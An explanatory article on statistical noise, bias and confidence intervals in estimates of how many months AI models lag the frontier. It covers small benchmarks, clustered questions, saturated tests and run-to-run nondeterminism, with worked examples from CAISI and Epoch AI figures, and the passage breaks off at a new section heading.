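# Statistical noise and confidence intervals in estimates of AI developer lags

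## What a lag estimate is and where its errors come from

A lag estimate is the estimated time, usually in months, between when the leading AI models reached some level of measured capability and when a follower reached the same level. Government institutes, research groups and AI developers publish such estimates. Most compare Chinese models with American ones, or open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The estimates are based on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers.

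CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published such an estimate in May 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI put the model about 8 months behind the frontier because its results resembled those of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier. CAISI gave a margin of error for the model's capability score but not for the 8-month lag, although it has described measurement science as the use of measured values "qualified with assessments of uncertainty".

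Other estimates of V4 Pro's lag give a first idea of the range of months the data allow, and they differ considerably. CAISI noted that V4 Pro looks level with American models only about 2 months old on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the lag at roughly 3 to 6 months, based on tests of general knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at hacking skills, and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that V4 Pro matched a model 5 months older on short tasks and fell below a model 7 months older on a long simulated attack.

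Some of that spread is probably real, since a model can be closer to the frontier in one skill than in another. The rest is error, which can enter at every step from the test questions to the final lag estimate in months.

### From test questions to months

A tester starts by giving the model questions and marking its answers. The benchmarks CAISI used for V4 Pro vary a lot in size. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which applies most of the same tests to a newer Chinese model, lists 30 problems in a mathematics benchmark, 285 challenges in a hacking benchmark and 489 repairs to real software in a third. The 30 mathematics problems are a sample of all problems of that kind, and a different 30 would have suited the model slightly better or slightly worse.

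Randomness in the runs adds error at the same point. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists variation from computer hardware and from the environment the model works in. The effect can be large. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one attempt out of ten. A tester who ran only one attempt would most likely have recorded a failure.

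The marked answers then become a score, typically a percentage. The score reflects both the model and its setup: the prompt, the token budget (how much text the model may process), the server, the grader and the scaffold, which is the software that lets the model use tools and work in steps. For the mathematics tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a prompt supplied by the developer, Z.ai. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI also warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in prompt, scaffold and budget. CAISI's own scores can also differ between publications. Its July assessment gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test with 41 software vulnerabilities, and its joint assessment with UK AISI about two weeks later gave it 24%. Neither publication explains the difference.

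Next the tester combines scores from many benchmarks into one capability value. CAISI does this with item response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The research group Epoch AI fits its own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both methods require choosing which benchmarks to include and how much each one counts, and that choice can move the lag by months. On CAISI's full set of tests, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model, for a lag of about 6 months. On the hacking tests alone, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, for a lag of about 4 months. For V4 Pro, CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it had the results, which guards against picking tests to suit a conclusion but doesn't show that the mix was the right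 one.

To assign a date to a capability value, the tester looks for the time when a leading model had the same value, and there is more than one reasonable way to do so. CAISI draws a straight trend line through the models that set a new record for their country. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the leading model was no better. For January to May 2026, this gave an average lag of 4 months behind closed models. That figure depends on a generous rule that counts a follower as caught up as soon as the older leader's advantage could plausibly be chance. When Epoch AI required the follower's best estimate to exceed the leader's, the same data gave 6 months. In its separate comparison of American and Chinese models, Epoch AI used a third rule, which counted scores within one ECI point of each other as equal.

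The last step is to subtract one date from another, which can introduce error because a model can have several dates. Epoch AI's data give OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, so the choice between them changes a lag behind o3 by almost four months. Epoch AI also points out that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so a lag behind public models may understate the lag behind the best models that exist.

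### Noise, bias and confidence intervals

These errors are of two kinds, noise and bias. Suppose a pupil can answer exactly 70% of the several thousand questions in a teacher's bank, and the teacher draws 100 of them at random for an exam. The pupil might score 66 on one draw and 75 on another without having learned or forgotten anything. This variation is noise, or chance error, and it averages out if the teacher repeats the exam many times with fresh questions. Now suppose the clock in the exam hall runs fast, so the pupil runs short of time and loses five points on every exam. This is bias, and repeating the exam in the same hall doesn't remove it. After a hundred more exams, the average would be very steady, but at 65 instead of 70.

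The choice of questions and the randomness of runs mostly add noise, which testers can shrink by using more questions and more runs. The setup, the mixture of benchmarks, the matching rule and the choice of release date tend to add bias. Testers can find bias only by changing something, such as the prompt, and checking how the result changes. AI papers often omit hidden biases of this sort, as Seryakov, a former particle physicist, complains in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*.

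The standard error measures the noise. It is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the true value. For the pupil it is about 4.6 points, and roughly two draws in three will give a score between 66 and 74. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, so a pupil who scores 70 gets an interval from about 61 to 79. The 95% means that if the teacher held the exam many times and worked out an interval after each one, about 95% of those intervals would contain the pupil's true 70%.

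By convention, researchers call a difference between two scores statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If two pupils sit separate 100-question exams and score 70 and 74, the gap is hardly evidence that either knows more, because pupils with equal knowledge would finish four or more points apart more than half the time. If they scored 70 and 90, the gap would be significant, because equal pupils would finish that far apart less than once in a thousand pairs of exams. Researchers often compute a 95% interval for the difference and check whether it excludes zero, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for its comparisons of model variants. A gap that isn't significant may still be real, because the exam may have been too short to show it. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models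 on the knowledge test MMLU and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours were not significant.

Readers often infer too much from a confidence interval. Strictly, the 95% is how often the method would produce intervals containing the true value over repeated samples, not the probability that this particular interval contains it. This distinction seldom changes a decision, and the interval's other limits matter more in practice.

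An interval covers only the sources of chance that the tester put into it. The coding benchmark *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which has 100 tasks and five runs per task, reports separate intervals for how much the score would change with another equally reasonable set of tasks and how much it would change if the same tasks were run again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise and shows how they add up to a total. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, CAISI's parent institute, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The difference between two models can be significant on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe. For a lag, the relevant accuracy is on the wider universe, because a claim that a developer is months behind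 is about capability, not 30 particular problems.

A confidence interval does not account for bias. *Beam Model Technical Report* says that its intervals leave out systematic grading errors, as well as the variation that would appear if the developer trained the same model twice. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that rewording the prompt or changing the AI grader can be enough to flip a ranking. The usual intervals ignore these effects, and they miss the true value more often as the data grow. The same thing happens in the clock example, where extra exams narrow the interval around 65 until it no longer includes the true value of 70.

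The number after a "±" sign can be either a standard error or half the width of a 95% interval, which is about twice as large. CAISI has published both. Its May 2026 capability value for V4 Pro, 800 ± 28, is a 95% interval. Its July 2026 score for the same model on PortBench, a test of translating programs between programming languages, is 43.8% ± 5.4, where 5.4 is the standard error, so the 95% interval is about 33% to 54%.

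### A lead in points and a lag in months

A lead is the amount by which one model outscores another at a given moment, in points or percent. Testers can often establish a lead beyond reasonable doubt. On CAISI's scale in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±28 points. The 460-point gap is far larger than that noise and corresponds to more than ten times better odds of solving a given task.

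The lag depends on the history of the leading models' scores as well as on the two scores being compared, and that history moves in jumps. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 set a level of 150.0 ECI points in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 in November. If a follower scores 149.9, leading models had reached its level by August. If it scores 150.5, the first leading model clearly above it is Gemini 3 Pro. That 0.6-point difference shortens the lag by more than three months, yet it is small compared with the 90% interval on GPT-5's own score, which runs from 146.4 to 157.6. The follower clearly trails the current frontier, but the number of months is uncertain.

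A lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is improving. Between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. Epoch AI has estimated that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. Models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A gap of 8 points is therefore equal to about 7 months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one. Even 7 months is longer than the 4 or 6 months that Epoch AI got for the same period by matching day by day.

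Any conversion of a score into a position among other scores has this problem. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance as a best estimate. The 95% lower confidence bound, which accounts for the small number of questions, the variation between runs and the small group of people who took the test, is only the 86th percentile. The human sample contributed about as much uncertainty as the questions did. In a lag estimate, earlier leading models take the place of the human sample, and their scores also have errors.

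## Small test sets: error from a limited number of questions

The first source of error in estimating a lag from test scores is the limited number of questions. Many current tests are small because questions that challenge the best models are expensive to write and check. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives FrontierMath and AIME as examples. FrontierMath, which more than 60 mathematicians helped to build, has around 300 problems, and some of its categories have fewer than three. AIME, a school mathematics competition used as an AI benchmark, has 15 problems.

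### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has probability p of correctly answering a question drawn at random from a large pool. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is p. A score is 1 − p above this average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average score, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

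The variances of independent answers add up, so the number of correct answers out of n has variance np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true p is unknown, so testers use the observed score instead. The usual 95% confidence interval then extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of that score. The table gives this half-width, in percentage points, for five tests that CAISI uses. OTIS-AIME 2025 tests competition mathematics, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive test hacking, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and SWE-Bench Verified tests software repair.

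| Test | Questions | Score 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 30 | ±17.9 | ±16.4 | ±14.3 | ±10.7 | ±7.8 |
| ExploitBench | 41 | ±15.3 | ±14.0 | ±12.2 | ±9.2 | ±6.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | ±7.0 | ±6.4 | ±5.6 | ±4.2 | ±3.0 |
| CTF-Archive | 285 | ±5.8 | ±5.3 | ±4.6 | ±3.5 | ±2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 489 | ±4.4 | ±4.1 | ±3.5 | ±2.7 | ±1.9 |

A model that scores 80% on OTIS-AIME's 30 mathematics problems could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 66% to 94%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. SWE-Bench Verified has 16 times as many questions as OTIS-AIME, so its intervals are a quarter as wide.

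Readers can also use the formula to check published error bars. CAISI reports GLM-5.2's score on GPQA Diamond as 91.4% ± 2.0, which matches the standard error the formula gives for 198 questions. For V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI reports 73.6% ± 2.8. The formula gives 2.0 for 489 tasks and 2.8 for about 250, so CAISI may have run that model on about half of the test.

This derivation assumes that the questions come from a "large pool." *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), by a researcher at Anthropic, made that assumption explicit for language models. It proposed treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of unseen questions. The score then estimates the model's underlying skill. Later work on the subject mostly builds on this treatment or disputes it.

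Miller also gives a version for tests with partial credit, in which the measured variance of the question scores replaces p(1 − p). Using p(1 − p) for such tests makes the intervals too wide, a mistake Miller found in the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 models. That report's intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow, because they were calculated without accounting for the grouping of questions by text.

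### Scores near 100%

Turning a standard error into an interval relies on the central limit theorem, the "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper, which says that the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is very good with thousands of questions, but it can fail badly on a small test, especially near the top of the scale. The bell curve is symmetric, whereas a model that scores 97% can have a true score at most three points higher. Testers also compute the standard error from the observed score, so a model that scores high by luck gets a smaller error bar too.

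Bowyer and colleagues used simulations, in which the true accuracy is known, to measure how often different types of confidence interval contain it. They drew 100 accuracies evenly from 0 to 100% and simulated 200 tests for each one at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the model's answers with replacement, also fell short of 95%.

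The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all accuracies, and the misses are most frequent near the ends of the scale, where the leading models now score. A model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 21% chance of answering every question on a 30-question test correctly. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true accuracy. Across all possible outcomes, the normal interval contains the true 95% only about 78% of the time.

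Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single score, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, contains every accuracy p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from p and not from the observed score. The Bayesian method starts with a prior that treats all accuracies as equally likely, then updates it with the test answers. The result is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number correct) and 1 + (number wrong), and the interval is its middle 95%.

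V4 Pro's 97% on OTIS-AIME 2025 corresponds to 29 correct answers out of 30. Here are the three intervals for that result and for a perfect score:

| Method | 29 of 30 correct | 30 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.2% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 83.3% to 99.4% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 83.3% to 99.2% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

The normal interval includes impossible accuracies above 100% and leaves out plausible ones in the high 80s. Wilson's lower limit is 83.3%. If that were the true accuracy, the standard error on 30 questions would be 6.8 points, and 1.96 times that is 13.3, which just reaches the observed 96.7%. The interval excludes lower accuracies because they would make 29 correct answers too unlikely. For the model with a true accuracy of 95%, the Wilson interval contains that value about 94% of the time.

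The main objection to the Bayesian interval is that its prior is arbitrary. Bowyer and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating models whose accuracies were bunched together instead of evenly spread. The Bayesian intervals came out too wide, which is safer than too narrow, and the problem faded quickly as the number of questions grew. An older "exact" method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, also contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, but it is wider than it needs to be.

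Miller recommends using the central limit theorem and Bowyer and colleagues recommend against it, but both accept the normal interval for thousands of independent questions. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a size at which it becomes safe. For a score of 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, the normal interval (71.2% to 78.8%) and the Wilson interval (71.0% to 78.6%) are nearly identical, but the choice between them matters a great deal on the 30 mathematics problems.

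### Questions that share a source

The discussion so far has assumed that each question adds new information. This is not true of many benchmarks, which ask several questions about the same text or make several questions from one original. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a tool from the social sciences. It adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of questions in the same group:

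SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum, over all such pairs, of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on questions i and j, s̄ is the average score over the whole test, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If a model tends to get both questions right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. A group whose scores are always identical counts as a single question, while the extra term is close to zero if the scores within groups are unrelated.

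Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column shows how many unrelated questions would have been equally informative, calculated from the ratio of the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics, the same problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 700 |
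| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,900 |

Clustering thus increases the error by anywhere from a negligible amount to a factor of three. The increase depends on the number of questions per source, m, and the correlation between the outcomes of two questions from the same source, ρ. Survey researchers have long estimated that the error grows by a factor of roughly √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

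Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on real results from benchmarks including GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. Qiu kept the test at 100 problems and drew them from fewer and fewer templates. The score typically varied between draws by 2.7 points with 100 templates, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with 10. The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, and the share of intervals containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

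Software repair is much less affected. The tasks in SWE-Bench Verified come from 12 code repositories, and across 129 public sets of results the typical correlation within a repository was only 0.034. Qiu found that 40 tasks from two repositories give about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. But even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. With about 41 tasks per repository, the survey formula widens the margin of error for the whole benchmark by a factor of 1.5, and the true factor is higher because a few repositories supply most of the tasks. The ±3.5 points in the first table at a score of 80% should therefore be more than ±5 for a claim about repairing software in general, rather than software in these 12 repositories.

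Corrections for clustering need a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu resampled whole repositories with a bootstrap, the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors also contained the true score too rarely on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the right coverage. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from separate data and uses it to widen the ordinary interval. For SWE-Bench Verified, Qiu used ten other systems' published results on the same tasks, and the widened intervals contained the true score 94% to 95% of the time. For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu used the same model's answers to variants of 15 other school problems. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98%, although the method worked less well for scores that give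 the model several attempts at each problem.

Some of CAISI's error bars seem to leave out clustering. ExploitBench has 41 software vulnerabilities with 16 "flags" each, which mark steps towards a working attack, and a model's score is the share of flags it captures. CAISI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% with a standard error of 0.9 points. It does not explain the calculation, but the formula gives 0.9 for about 1,970 independent answers, or three passes over all 656 flags. Flags for the same vulnerability are steps in one attack, so they are far from independent. If GLM-5.2 captured either all or none of the flags for each vulnerability, the standard error would be 6.4 points. The right standard error for a claim about vulnerabilities of this kind is between 0.9 and 6.4 points, and finding it would require the results for each vulnerability.

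The same thing happens when a tester asks each question several times and pools the answers, which Miller warns against. CAISI's figure for V4 Pro on OTIS-AIME 2025, 97.1% ± 1.2, fits 204 correct answers out of 210, or seven runs through the 30 problems. If the six wrong answers fell on six different problems, a standard error of 1.2 points is about right. If all six were on one problem, the standard error across problems is 2.9 points. GPT-5.5's published score on this test is 100.0% ± 0.0, but repeating the same 30 problems can't show how it would do on others.

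### Is the benchmark the whole exam?

One could object that a benchmark score has no sampling error when the tester asks every question, because sampling error comes from seeing only part of a population. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) makes this argument about language models that screen papers for systematic reviews, which are exhaustive surveys of the research on one question. Under this argument, a researcher who has the model's decision and the correct decision for every abstract in a review has the complete population, so "the concept of sampling error is meaningless". The paper does call for intervals when researchers check a model on some of the abstracts to decide whether to trust it with the rest, or when they want to know whether one model is better in general.

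The objection is right for claims about the test itself, because anyone repeating the evaluation would use the same questions, so differences in difficulty between them aren't noise. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, lists cases where the fixed set of questions is the proper target, such as reporting performance on a published benchmark or auditing a fixed bank of test items. A model that always solves 15 of the 30 OTIS-AIME problems and never solves the other 15 would score 50% every time. That score has no error as a measure of performance on those 30 problems, but it has an error of ±18 points as an estimate of how the model would do on other problems of the same kind.

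Real models fall between these extremes, and the two answers differ widely. Ye cites work by Zhou and colleagues on code-writing tests with repeated runs, in which the usual pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. On *Watson & Holmes*, a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, the choice of questions contributes a standard error of 0.15 to a model's score, and the variation between runs contributes 0.08. The standard error is therefore 0.08 for a claim about those 37 questions, but 0.17 for a claim about reasoning of this kind, which has to include both sources of error.

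NIST's guidance distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on similar questions. Testers can choose which to estimate, but NIST asks them to state their choice in writing. In an example with GPQA Diamond, NIST shows that the ordinary formula gives valid intervals for accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, but intervals that are much too wide for accuracy on the fixed 198 questions. The full document, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), adds a regression method similar to item response theory. In tests on 22 models, this method produced narrower intervals for the wider set, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

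The objection fails for lags because they are claims about capability, so their intervals have to include the error from the choice of questions. This is true even when two models answer the same questions, although comparing them question by question cancels part of the error.

A stronger objection is that benchmark questions are not random draws from any population. GPQA Diamond contains only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, and OTIS-AIME 2025 comes from a single mock competition. Miller's super-population is openly hypothetical, and the interval shows only how much the score would vary with other questions made in the same way, not how the model would do on a different style of mathematics. That further error is bias, which the interval does not include, so the interval is best read as the minimum uncertainty about ability.

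### Saturated tests

In the first table, the intervals get narrower as scores approach 100%. On 30 questions, the half-width is 17.9 points at a score of 50% and 7.8 points at 95%. However, high scores measure ability less precisely, because near the ceiling a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in score.

Suppose one model has ten times another's odds of solving any given problem, a gap of 400 points on CAISI's capability scale. If the weaker model scores 50% on a 30-question test, the stronger one scores 91%, a difference of about 12 questions. If the weaker model scores 97%, the stronger one scores 99.7%, a difference of less than one question.

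When ability is measured in log-odds, as in CAISI's model, a small increase d in ability raises a score of p by p(1 − p)d, assuming that all questions are equally hard. Dividing the standard error of the score by p(1 − p) gives the standard error of the ability, which is 1/√(np(1 − p)) for a test of n questions. For 30 questions, this is 63 points on CAISI's scale at a score of 50%, and 186 points at 97%. The 95% confidence interval at a score of 97% is therefore roughly ±360 points, which is most of the 460-point overall gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. The standard error is also large on tests where models solve almost nothing.

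The mathematics tests in CAISI's July 2026 table are near their ceiling. The five models in the table scored between 97.1% and 100% on OTIS-AIME 2025, between 95.5% and 97.7% on a 55-problem competition test, and between 95.0% and 98.7% on a 58-problem one. The same models ranged from 42% to 80% on PortBench and from 32% to 71% on CTF-Archive. Rankings near the ceiling also mean little. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview came first on PortBench and last on the 58-problem mathematics test, behind both Chinese models.

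These tests were hard enough to separate older models, but they are too easy for newer ones. In an earlier comparison by CAISI, seven models ranged from 58.3% to 91.9% on OTIS-AIME 2025, a spread of about ten questions, and from 71.2% to 86.9% on GPQA.

Saturation makes followers look closer than they are. V4 Pro outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests in May 2026, including by 97% to 92% on OTIS-AIME 2025, so on mathematics alone it had no lag behind that model. On PortBench it trailed by 44% to 60%. V4 Pro may be relatively strong at competition mathematics, but a five-point gap on 30 problems is one or two questions, and tests this close to the ceiling can't show whether it is. Adding more questions of the same difficulty would be inefficient, because at a score of 97% it takes about 260 questions to measure ability as precisely as 30 questions do at 50%.

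## Run-to-run variation: the same model, the same test, a different score

Good questions are expensive, so testers often get more data by giving a model the same questions again. The score usually changes, even when the model and setup stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings. The best and worst runs of the same combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Averaging several runs removes some of this noise, but because the questions repeat, the estimate of capability is much less precise than the number of answers suggests.

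### Why identical runs differ

Much of the variation comes from randomness in how a language model chooses words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same question should always get the same answer.

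In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes that order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, identifies varying server load as the main cause of the differences at temperature zero. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can swap them, and the rest of the answer then builds on different text.

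tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) describes the company's test. A thousand identical requests to Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, produced 80 different answers at temperature zero. Once the engineers had made the arithmetic independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix makes the model slower, by 61.5% in the company's version and by about 34% in a later one, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Testers who reach a model through its developer's service can't apply the fix themselves.

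Small differences grow when a model works as an agent, because each action determines what it reads next. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' tasks, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a change to Django, a web framework. One run then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. Temperature zero didn't make scores steadier, and it lowered one agent's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a tester who uses it may be measuring a weaker system.

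An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. A long calculation may finish on a fast machine but hit the time limit on a busy one. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference in scores between the most and least generous machine resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. This is a bias if the tester always uses the same small machines, and partly noise if their load varies. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since adjusted the time, processors and memory for its tasks, and has fewer timeouts and errors than the previous version. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, points out that test environments can also drift as the outside software they rely on changes, so the same test may differ slightly a few months later.

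### How much extra runs narrow the interval

Suppose a test has n questions and the tester runs each one K times. The model solves question i with probability pᵢ, which is close to 1 for some questions and close to 0 for others. Two variances matter:

- The between-question variance, σ_b², is the variance of the pᵢ across questions. It is large when the model finds some questions easy and others very hard.
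- The within-question variance, σ_w², is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It is zero if the model always gets the same result on the same question.

The average of K attempts at a question has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K around pᵢ. Averaging over n questions then divides everything by n:

SE² = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nK)

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives this in full. With one run per question, the variance between questions and the variance between runs add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average score, so the formula reduces to the one for a single score. Adding questions shrinks both terms, but adding runs per question shrinks only the run-to-run term.

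Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances for 16 models on 99 programming problems. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, σ_b² was 0.188 and σ_w² was 0.055. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had the largest share of within-question variance among the models they could compare fairly, the values were 0.090 and 0.064. The table shows the half-width of the 95% interval, in percentage points, calculated from these values using the formula. The last column applies only to claims about the same 99 problems, where the between-question term drops out because the problems never change.

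| Runs per problem | GPT-4.1, new problems | Gemini 3 Flash, new problems | GPT-4.1, same 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±9.7 | ±7.7 | ±4.6 |
| 2 | ±9.1 | ±6.9 | ±3.3 |
| 5 | ±8.8 | ±6.3 | ±2.1 |
| 10 | ±8.7 | ±6.1 | ±1.5 |
| Unlimited | ±8.5 | ±5.9 | 0 |

Ten runs of GPT-4.1 cost ten times as much as one but narrow the interval for new problems by only one point. Spending the money for a second run on 99 new problems instead would reduce the half-width from 9.7 to 6.9 points.

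### Why pooling the runs goes wrong

In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3 where the researchers could set it. LeetCode's judge marked the programs by running them against hidden tests. Excluding one problem with missing responses left 15,840 marked programs.

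On average, a model had the same outcome in all five runs on 80% of the problems. The correlation between two runs at the same problem, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), was 0.744 for the median model and ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Compared with a single run, even unlimited runs would therefore narrow the confidence interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Pooling a model's five runs and treating its 495 answers as 495 separate questions gives the wrong confidence interval. For GPT-4.1, which scored 59.6%, the pooled interval is 8.6 points wide from end to end. The correct width is 18.2 points for a claim about new problems of this kind, and 4.1 points for a claim about the 99 problems themselves. The pooled interval is therefore about half the correct width for the first claim and about twice the correct width for the second. For the median model, it is too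 narrow by a factor of 2.05 for the first claim and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for the second.

The errors go in opposite directions because pooling treats all the differences among the 495 answers as chance. For a claim about these 99 problems, that overstates the noise, because the hard problems will still be hard in the next run. For a claim about new problems, it understates the noise, because the test has only 99 different problems, not 495. The correction for new problems is the same as for questions that share a source, with each problem's five runs as a group. It multiplies the pooled standard error by √(1 + 4 × 0.744), or about 2. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the pooled 95% interval contained the model's true accuracy on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

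The mistake gets worse with more runs. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent on 20 tasks, with success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 100%. After 20 runs of each task, the pooled standard error was 2.5 points and the correct one was 7.3. With 100 runs, the pooled error would fall to about 1 point, but the correct one would typically stay above 6 because there would still be only 20 tasks.

This variation limits how much of a ranking one can believe. Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models and compared each of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the same problems. They could not tell the models apart at the 95% level in 12 of those pairs, including both neighbouring pairs among the top three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro (86.7%), OpenAI's o4-mini (86.1%) and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (84.0%). The three pairs they could tell apart had gaps of 6.9 to 8.3 points, while the largest gap among the other 12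 was 5.5 points.

Repeating a test is still useful. Zhou and colleagues estimate that it is worthwhile for precision alone once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, which is likely when experts have to write and check the problems. A tester also needs at least two runs to estimate σ_w², and Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot of two or three. Their figures come from short programming problems at a low temperature, and σ_w² can be much larger in other settings.

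### Agents vary more

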